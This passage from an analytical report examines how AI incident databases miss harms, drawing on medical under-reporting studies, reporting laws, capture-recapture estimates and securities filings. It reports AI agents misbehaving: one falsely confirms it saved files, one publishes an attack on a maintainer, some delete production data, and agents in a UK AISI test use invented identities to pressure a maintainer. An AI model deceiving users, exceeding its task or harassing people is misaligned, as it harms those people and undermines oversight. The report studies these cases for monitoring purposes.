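Incidents at prominent companies are also more visible than those at obscure ones. *Whose Risks Count?* lists the over-representation of large, English-speaking companies among its limitations. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, Google's parent. Some of that must be because so many people use ChatGPT. But journalists also have less reason to write about bad advice from a little-known company's chatbot than about the same advice from ChatGPT, and the database cannot show how much of the difference in incident counts is due to fame.

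The language of news coverage also affects which incidents are recorded, especially in the AIID, which Stanford HAI describes as skewed towards English-language media. Atherton's summer batch is a rough test of this. After noticing reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local coverage and worked backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, and the oldest event dates from August 2025. The Kosovo entries include fabricated election news on TikTok and a scam video that impersonated a journalist from the public broadcaster.

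Most of these events had received little or no media coverage outside Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to use such a cluster to measure how often harm occurs in a country, because it partly reflects what an editor chose to research. Likewise, if nobody has searched a country's local news in this way, a short list of incidents is weak evidence that little has happened there.

Translation would not solve the problem of slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* analyzed 1,331 child-related incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a third public repository called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AIID. Sexualization and sexual exploitation together account for 447 cases, about a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79. The researchers also listed desensitization as a possible psychological harm but found no incidents of it.

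Slow harms rarely produce an event to report, so the researchers warn against reading the study's counts as a ranking of how common the harms are. A slow harm can enter the data when it ends in a reportable event. In one case, a fourteen-year-old boy developed a relationship with a companion chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers classified the incident by its outcome, as a loss of life. If he had survived and simply become more isolated, the case would probably not have been in the data.

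Every case in the study came through an adult intermediary, such as a journalist, a lawyer or a regulator, and none contains a child's own account. In 112 cases, the available reporting had too little detail for the researchers to say what kind of harm the individual child had suffered.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate harm in private conversations without relying on news reports. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied this share by the estimated number of US chatbot users and by the rate at which OpenAI's models gave undesired responses in OpenAI's own tests, which was about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. They estimated that a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in roughly 2.4 million conversations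 in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024.

Two out of 2.4 million is not an estimate of d, because the calculation assumes that users of every chatbot behave like users of ChatGPT. It also takes failure rates from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, which may overstate failures in ordinary ones, and a poor reply may not hurt anyone. The calculation still shows that a list of news stories is the wrong way to measure this kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that measuring it requires surveys and data from the companies that run the chatbots.

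### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report can reveal incidents that never become news. Self-driving cars are the clearest case, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. For AI in general, the duties are newer and narrower. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws that specifically require reports of AI incidents.

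The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

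| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports |
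| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident, as above | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm; theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control of it, that causes death or injury; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymized annual summary from 2027 |
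| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No duty to publish reports |

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *The National Law Review*, an EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

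The Porto company's deleted database would probably trigger none of these duties. A coding agent is not usually a high-risk system under the EU act, and the loss of one small company's records may not count as serious harm to property. The loss is also far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Mengesha and colleagues object that even the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

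Reporting systems can also miss much larger events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The breach fell below California's threshold for a mandatory report, although the EU received a notification. The wording of the rules partly explains the difference. Under California's law, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company may cause neither. The EU's code of practice has no such condition for serious cybersecurity breaches, which providers that have signed the code should report within five days. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, a Californian who relied on the state's reporting system would not have known about it.

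Reports that do reach a government add little to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. California exempts individual reports from public-records requests. The exemption may encourage companies to be frank, and officials who can read the reports will have better evidence than before. But a member of the public who finds no incidents in the AIID cannot tell whether the authorities have received any reports.

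If California's annual summary lists no critical safety incidents for 2026, that will be fair evidence that developers knew of none that met the definition, since a company that conceals one risks a penalty. The law does not require developers to report break-ins without injuries, deleted databases or chatbots that encourage self-harm, so the summary will not show whether those occurred.

### How much medicine misses

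Mengesha and colleagues say that news-based databases capture only a fraction of all AI harms, but they do not estimate how large that fraction is. Medical researchers have measured under-reporting in their field for decades by finding harmed patients independently of the reporting system and then checking how many of them appear in it.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports of drug side effects with other evidence, such as intensive monitoring of patients. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, which corresponds to a d of 0.06. In the middle half of the studies, the share ranged from 82% to 98%.

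Serious drug reactions often went unreported. In general practice studies that compared all reactions with more serious ones, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Even when researchers looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

Hospitals miss a similar share of their own errors and complications. Classen and colleagues (2011), in the journal *Health Affairs*, reviewed the records of 795 patients at three large US hospitals that already had substantial safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched the records for "triggers" that suggest something went wrong, such as an order for an antidote, and read the records containing them more closely. The study's methods together found 393 adverse events. The record review found 354 of them, and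 the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained four.

In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' own systems had captured about 14% of the harmful events identified in patients' records. Doctors reviewed the records of a sample of older and disabled patients on the federal Medicare programme who had left hospital in October 2008. Investigators then asked the hospitals which of the harmful events they had on file. Staff had not thought of most of the missed events as something to report.

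The studies that found 1% and 14% examined different hospitals and defined and looked for harm somewhat differently. A broad definition includes many minor events that nobody would bother to report, so an under-reporting rate means little unless readers know how the study defined harm.

Aviation's incident records, which AI policy papers often hold up as a model, also have gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a project that merges official accident data from many countries, cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. Pilots in Greece told researchers that fear of blame and career worries kept them from reporting lesser incidents. Employees who supervise AI agents may well have the same fears about reporting.

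There are good reasons to distrust any estimate of total AI incidents that applies the medical figures directly to AI. If the AIID missed 94% of incidents, its 362 entries for 2025 would mean a total of about 6,000. At rates of 82% and 98%, the total would be about 2,000 and 18,000, respectively.

AI incidents could be missed more often than medical ones. Doctors and nurses are trained to recognize harm and have a form for reporting it, while the Porto company's employee has neither the training nor the form. Hospitals also keep a record of every patient, which allowed Classen and colleagues to go back and look for harm. Many AI systems leave no comparable record for an outsider to examine.

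Recording could also be better for AI than for medicine, at least for some harms. Doctors often leave a side effect unreported because it is already well known, whereas an AI failure can attract journalists because it is strange and new. An AI company can also search millions of stored conversations automatically, which a hospital could not do with paper charts. The company's internal record may therefore be much more complete than a hospital's voluntary reporting system, even if the public never sees it.

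The medical studies show that a reporting system can miss most of the harm it exists to record, even when trained professionals run it and nobody is trying to hide a disaster. Volunteers who collect news stories are unlikely to do much better at recording ordinary AI failures.

### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

When nobody has a complete record, two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate the total. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists first used it on animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

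Suppose one list contains 300 AI incidents, another contains 200, and 60 incidents appear on both. The first list therefore contains 60 of the 200 incidents on the second list, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list also contains about 30% of all incidents. Since it has 300, the total is about 1,000. In general, if the lists contain a and b incidents and share m, the estimated total is

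a × b / m.

The two lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, so about 560 are missing from both. The method also gives an estimate of d, which is 0.3 for the first list and 60/300, or 0.2, for the second.

All of this depends on the lists being independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor are not independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably have a substantial overlap in sources, and an incident that makes headlines is likely to appear in both.

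Suppose instead that 1,000 incidents happen but only 400 reach the press. One database records 300 of those 400 and the other independently records 200, so they share about 150. The formula gives 300 × 200 / 150 = 400, which is a good estimate of the number of incidents in the news but leaves out the 600 that the press never covered. The two databases contain 350 different incidents between them, so an analyst would conclude that only 50 were missing from both, when the true number was 650.

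Bad matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If the analyst in the first example recognizes only 40 of the 60 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Duplicates also raise the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. Anyone applying this method to the real databases would have to clean the OECD's entries first. Even then, the result would probably be too low, and would be better read as an estimate of newsworthy incidents than of all incidents.

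A list from a source other than news reports would be more useful. Insurance claims, hospital records or a developer's internal logs could each contain incidents that no reporter had heard of. Shaffer Shane and colleagues avoided relying on journalists by collecting screenshots and chat links that users had posted on the social network X. But a list of posts and a list of news stories are not fully independent either, because journalists also read X. For example, the story of a coding agent at the software company Replit first appeared there and then attracted wide attention.

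### Whether media attention inflates the counts

Reliance on the news may also make AI look more dangerous than it is. The AIID accepts alleged harms, and many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "purportedly". One entry concerns an allegation that ChatGPT helped a man plan a mass shooting. An entry like this shows that somebody blamed an AI system, but the shooting might still have happened without one.

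Press attention can also make recorded incidents rise when actual incidents don't. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in each of two years, and growing press interest raises d, the share that gets recorded, from 0.1 to 0.2. The count doubles from 100 to 200 although AI has become no more dangerous. Attention can even grow while danger falls. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that news coverage per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while the accidents became rarer.

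Growing use is another explanation for rising counts. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which users sought support over self-harm roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while those with a poor response increased by a factor of about 1.7. If these figures are right, chatbots did more harm in total but less per conversation. The researchers have only medium confidence in this, and their model gives a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell.

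Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, reach a similar result for AI more broadly. They combined AIID entries, lawsuits and companies' reports of misuse into one index, compared it with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025, and found that use had grown substantially faster than incidents. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, and the comparison has only three annual data points. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the AIID's rising totals as proof that the risk per use of AI is increasing.

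Trout and colleagues expect press attention to inflate the AIID's count, but they suspect that under-reporting has a far larger effect. They also expect journalists to lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. Their comparison of the two effects is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how often AI fails inside businesses, which have reputations to protect.

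Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to separate growth in AI incidents from growth in attention to them. They looked for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the monthly number of incidents they found on X grew by a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew by a factor of 1.7. More discussion therefore does not seem to explain the whole increase, though more people using agents might. They did not count how many tasks agents carried out, so the study cannot show that the typical agent became less reliable.

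An incident database can overcount some incidents and miss others. The OECD monitor, for example, can list one suicide several times and omit a thousand cases in which an AI deleted a database. Removing the duplicates would answer the sceptics' complaint about the suicide, but the list would still omit the deletions. The rise in the AIID's count from 233 to 362 is weak evidence that AI became more dangerous in 2025, because nobody has measured how the detection rate, d, changed between the two years.

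## What outside researchers can examine

To find AI incidents that never reach the news, somebody has to examine the systems or the records of their use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a case on X in which a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, claimed to have saved some files. The user asked it twice to check, and it confirmed that it had saved them. It had not, and the user lost the data. A university researcher might want to know whether this was a fluke or has happened to thousands of people.

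### What an investigation would need

The model is the easiest thing to access. For a few dollars, the researcher can give Opus 4.6 test tasks through an API, a connection that lets her software send requests to Anthropic's computers. She can count how often the agent claims to have saved a file when it hasn't, but she can't look inside the model to find out why. An API was the most common form of release among the notable models of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), and few developers published their training code.

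An outside researcher also needs access to the version of the model that had the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that even OpenAI was unsure of the cause and suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so an outsider who began testing in June could not have reproduced the problem.

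An outside researcher's tests would show how often an AI agent fails on her tasks, but not how many customers have lost files. She would need customers' activity logs to find that out. Developers also use their models for their own work, sometimes before releasing them, so she would need records of that internal use too.

| What an investigator needs | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A released model with its normal safeguards | Anyone who pays for access, or anyone at all if the model is free to download |
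| A closed model with its safeguards off | The developer and selected testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Older versions and their standing instructions | The developer; outsiders can use an old version only while the company still offers it |
| Customers' activity logs | The developer and the customer, if they keep them |
| Records of internal use | The developer; at Anthropic, also six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models |
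| Permission to test a model's safeguards | Testers with an agreement; other researchers depend on each company's terms |

### Permission to test

Researchers who test a chatbot's safeguards often have to try to get past them, as criminals do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that terms of service written to deter misuse also deter honest research, because researchers fear account suspensions and lawsuits.

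Longpre and colleagues asked the major developers for a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find, and a technical safe harbor, under which it would not suspend their accounts. Some companies already gave chosen researchers special access, but they considered this a poor substitute, partly because such programmes are not independent of the company.

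Changing the law might not be enough without the second promise, because a legal exemption would not restore a suspended account. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on generative AI from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

In 2025, Longpre and a larger group of co-authors extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended standard reports for flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept such reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected.

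Restrictive terms of service probably leave a larger gap in the evidence on dangerous misuse than in the evidence on everyday errors. A researcher studying how an AI agent loses files has little to fear from the terms, because she only gives it ordinary tasks. A researcher testing whether the same agent would help someone plan a poisoning runs a greater risk that the company will penalize him, unless it has promised not to.

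### What companies publish

Outsiders would need less access if companies published more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded thirteen developers on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023, according to *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

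The drop from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The 2025 edition added questions about data, usage and monitoring, and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, according to Exame. A company could have published as much as in 2024 and still received a lower score.

The low scores on particular topics matter more to the monitoring argument than the average score. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. xAI and Midjourney published nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

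These grades are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models they are based on, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3. All three companies have since released several newer models and may disclose more or less about them.

### Government institutes and embedded evaluators

Government testers can often examine a model before the public can. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. In its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart, the institute found that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet could complete 36% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. It also found that users could trick the model into giving answers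 its safeguards should have prevented.

By June 2026 the US government was deciding who could use some new models. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, described reports that the White House had told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 while officials approved customers one by one. He welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release.

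Testing before release can show what a model is able to do, but not how it has affected customers, because none have used it yet.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outsiders look inside the companies. Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators, as the Indian news agency ANI reported that month. On 15 October, within five weeks of its pledge, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

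METR has unusually generous terms for an outsider. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

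However, customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. So even the closest outside observers of a frontier developer can't check its customers' logs for deleted databases or lost files. They are much better placed to find near misses in Anthropic's own use of its models.

Other arrangements are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's work with the consulting firm Accenture is at an early stage, and its talks with Hugging Face have not yet produced an agreement. NDTV describes no team like METR's at OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and both choose their own reviewers.

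METR's first publications after the announcement came from earlier arrangements, so they don't show how well the new terms work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

A larger study, by METR, followed on 5 November. METR had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most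 informative. The company said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check much of the evidence for them.

Outside access can reassure people as well as alarm them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's agreement that the risks were low is much stronger evidence of safety than an empty incident database, because METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data.

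Some experts get access by taking jobs at AI companies. Hashim lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suggests that access may attract them even more than the pay. They will see more as employees than they could before, but they will no longer be outside researchers.

### A search of public posts

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X without needing any company's cooperation. Over five months they collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.

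A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence that an AI system had schemed or done something related, such as ignoring an instruction. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5. After they merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

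Most of the 698 incidents were borderline, with 516 scoring 5. A score of 5 means that scheming is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about the post's credibility. Another 152 incidents scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. An AI agent proposed a change to the code, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such an attack.

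In most cases, the harm was small or easy to undo. One exception was an agent that deleted a service's entire production system, including two and a half years of student submissions. The researchers found no catastrophic incident.

The count of 698 could be too high. The researchers compared Opus 4.6 with two human reviewers on 52 posts, and it agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to measure a rare error. By the rule of three, the error rate could be almost 6% even if the model made no mistakes on them. If it wrongly accepted one unsuitable post in every 400, about 450 of the 895 would be mistakes. The researchers read many of the high-scoring cases themselves, so the doubt is greatest for the 516 at the threshold. Some screenshots may also be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood the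 request.

The actual number of such incidents is still probably much higher. Many people who see an agent misbehave don't post about it, and professional developers often can't share their screens because of confidentiality rules. X also attracts technology enthusiasts, so the sample probably contains too many coding agents and too few hospital or school systems. The study has no count of trouble-free conversations, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate for any model.

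The comparison with the AI Incident Database is the most useful result for the monitoring argument. The database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents that the researchers found. Even if half of those were errors, a few people searching one website would have found many minor incidents that the database lacked.

### Ten test runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more serious behaviour by accident. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. Agents assigned to attack a simulated network had also taken action against real people and organizations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs.

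In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but called the episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that another independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

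Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure averages seven models with very different results. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. They averaged about nine runs each, however, so any one of them could have a true rate of 25% and still fairly easily produce none.

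The runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. An ordinary margin of error around the 8% would therefore be too narrow.

A company also can't use the rate to predict how often its own agents will do this. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination that ordinary customers don't get. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI is unsure when they were treating the situation as fictional. However, some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

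The ten runs do prove that current models can behave this way without anyone asking them to. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran, and AISI noticed only three days later through general security monitoring. AISI is a specialist institute and had complete logs, so a small company that leaves an agent running and rarely reads its logs could easily take longer to notice, or never notice. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

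### Whether mass use already amounts to monitoring

A sceptic can reply that no research programme could match the scrutiny AI already gets. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems, many of them would enjoy exposing a failure, and a screenshot takes seconds to post. Researchers can also download open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, and study them without asking permission. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models only about four months behind closed ones. In the ranking it reproduces from 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

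The sceptic is largely right about bad answers that users can recognize. Users quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. In May 2025, they also noticed when xAI's Grok chatbot began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. If a popular chatbot often did something this conspicuous, d would be close to 1, and a lack of complaints would be good evidence that it didn't. Mass use is less reliable for revealing errors when users can't tell that an answer is wrong. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline for an appeal may discover the mistake only after missing it, and may then blame herself.

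Patterns across users are harder to see. Suppose a hiring assistant rates applicants with foreign names slightly lower than equally qualified applicants. Each score looks plausible, so no recruiter has a strange answer to post. An outside researcher could detect the bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name, if she thought to test for it. She would need records from the companies that used the assistant to find out how many people had lost interviews. Developers can search their own logs for such patterns, but outsiders see only the results that developers publish.

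Many of an agent's actions have no human witness. The user on X discovered the false claim about the saved files because the data disappeared. If the agent had saved them with a few figures changed, the user might never have found out. Having more users would not help much, because each of them delegates work to the agent to avoid watching it.

The public cannot see internal deployments either, unless a failure has effects outside the company. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding tool used inside Amazon's cloud business that deleted and rebuilt part of a system, causing a 13-hour outage. The full details are still not public. If the tool had damaged only internal files, outsiders would probably have heard nothing.

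Open-weight models help researchers study what AI systems can do, and a weakness found in one may exist in closed models too. They are less useful for tracing a weakness to its origin, because none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with full information about its training data. Open models can also make harm harder to detect. When a fraudster uses a closed model, the developer may have a log of what he asked for. If he runs an open model on his own computer, no company has a log. Only the victims could then report the fraud, and they may not know that he used AI.

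## What AI companies know and do not publish

Outsiders can read few of the logs that would show how often AI systems fail, so the public record depends heavily on what companies look for and publish. A company that has published nothing about a harm may be withholding a finding, may have data that nobody has analysed, or may never have looked for the harm.

A hypothetical company runs a companion chatbot for lonely people. One of its analysts finds that the heaviest users see their friends less every month, and her manager decides not to publish the result. The company also stores every conversation, but nobody has searched for the ones in which users mention skipping work to keep chatting. A colleague proposes asking new users how lonely they feel and asking again a year later, but the company drops the idea on a lawyer's advice.

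The public learns nothing in any of these cases. A leak or a court order could still reveal the analyst's result, and an auditor with access could search the stored conversations, but the survey was never run, so there are no answers to obtain. Only the manager has concealed a known harm, so it would be unfair to treat every gap in the record as a cover-up.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding findings or has none. For example, Microsoft did not publish a report on Bing Chat's threats to users in 2023. Casper and colleagues attribute this to public relations, since a report would have helped other researchers but not Microsoft's image. That motive is plausible, but it does not establish what Microsoft had found. Its engineers may have written a full analysis that the company kept private, or they may have fixed the symptoms without working out the cause.

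### Why companies keep quiet

In theory, companies' interest in protecting their reputations can push them to disclose bad news. Suppose customers know that every AI company has measured how often its coding agent deletes files by mistake. The company with the lowest rate publishes it. Customers then suspect the others of hiding high rates, so the company with the next lowest rate publishes too, and so on. Eventually only the worst company hasn't published, and customers can infer that it is the worst.

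*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) lists several things that can interrupt this process, including uncertainty, reputational concerns, managers' own interests and the disadvantage of giving information to competitors. It also cites evidence that managers delay bad news or disclose it selectively.

If customers don't know whether an AI company has measured its agent's error rate, a company that publishes nothing may simply not have measured it. A company with bad results can therefore withhold them and appear to have none. For the same reason, a company that expects bad results may prefer not to measure at all.

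Liability also discourages companies from recording what they know. In many lawsuits it matters whether a company knew about a danger, and a memo about a chatbot feeding some users' delusions could become the plaintiff's strongest evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that businesses should avoid writing such things down for this reason. If employees follow it, the company suffers as well as the public. An engineer who raises a problem only by phone leaves no record for her successor, and the company may repeat the mistake. Ignorance is not a complete defence either, because courts can hold a company responsible for a danger it should have discovered.

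Competition is a better excuse for withholding some facts than others. A detailed account of why a model failed may reveal how the developer trained it, and Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting evidence from METR's study of its research. But a rival would learn very little about building a better agent from a count of the customer databases that an agent had deleted.

A company can also leave data unanalysed for innocent reasons. Searching millions of private conversations for signs of harm takes money, experts who know what to look for, and safeguards for users' privacy.

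### Recorded incidents in securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors in their filings about material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be held legally liable for misleading investors. Two 2026 studies examined how many recorded AI incidents appear in these filings.

Chincholikar and Chawla took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. They searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the 12 months after each incident. The companies specifically described only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%). For another three, they mentioned a related lawsuit or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology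 or harm, and for 22 the researchers found nothing related.

Even the general language covered both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice might have warned investors about chatbots in general but not about physical harm.

Most of the incidents that companies described had cost them money or caused them legal trouble. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car unit. But companies described none of the 57 incidents that involved errors by generative AI, and they did not mention legal consequences from any of them.

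*Whose Risks Count?* set an easier test by checking whether a company had warned investors about the type of harm that occurred. The researchers used the 1,901 incidents from three public databases for which a company involved had filed an annual report beforehand and another regular report afterwards. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of each.

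For 950 of the incidents, or half, the company did not name the type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. Companies covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent, had warned in its filings of the type of harm in the Gemini case but not in the Turkish one.

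Companies now warn about a much wider range of risks, but they rarely report incidents that have happened. The share of incidents whose type of risk went unmentioned in companies' warnings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's 1.3%. The two results are not independent, because both studies use the AI Incident Database and a few large companies dominate both samples.

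Neither study shows that a company broke the law or concealed anything. A misleading AI-generated image in Google Search may embarrass Alphabet, but it is probably too minor relative to the company's revenue for investors to need to know about it. A company may also have discussed an incident in a blog post or press release, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search. They found too few disclosures to tell whether companies are more open about serious incidents. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents, or at least their legal consequences, and four of the 215 least serious.

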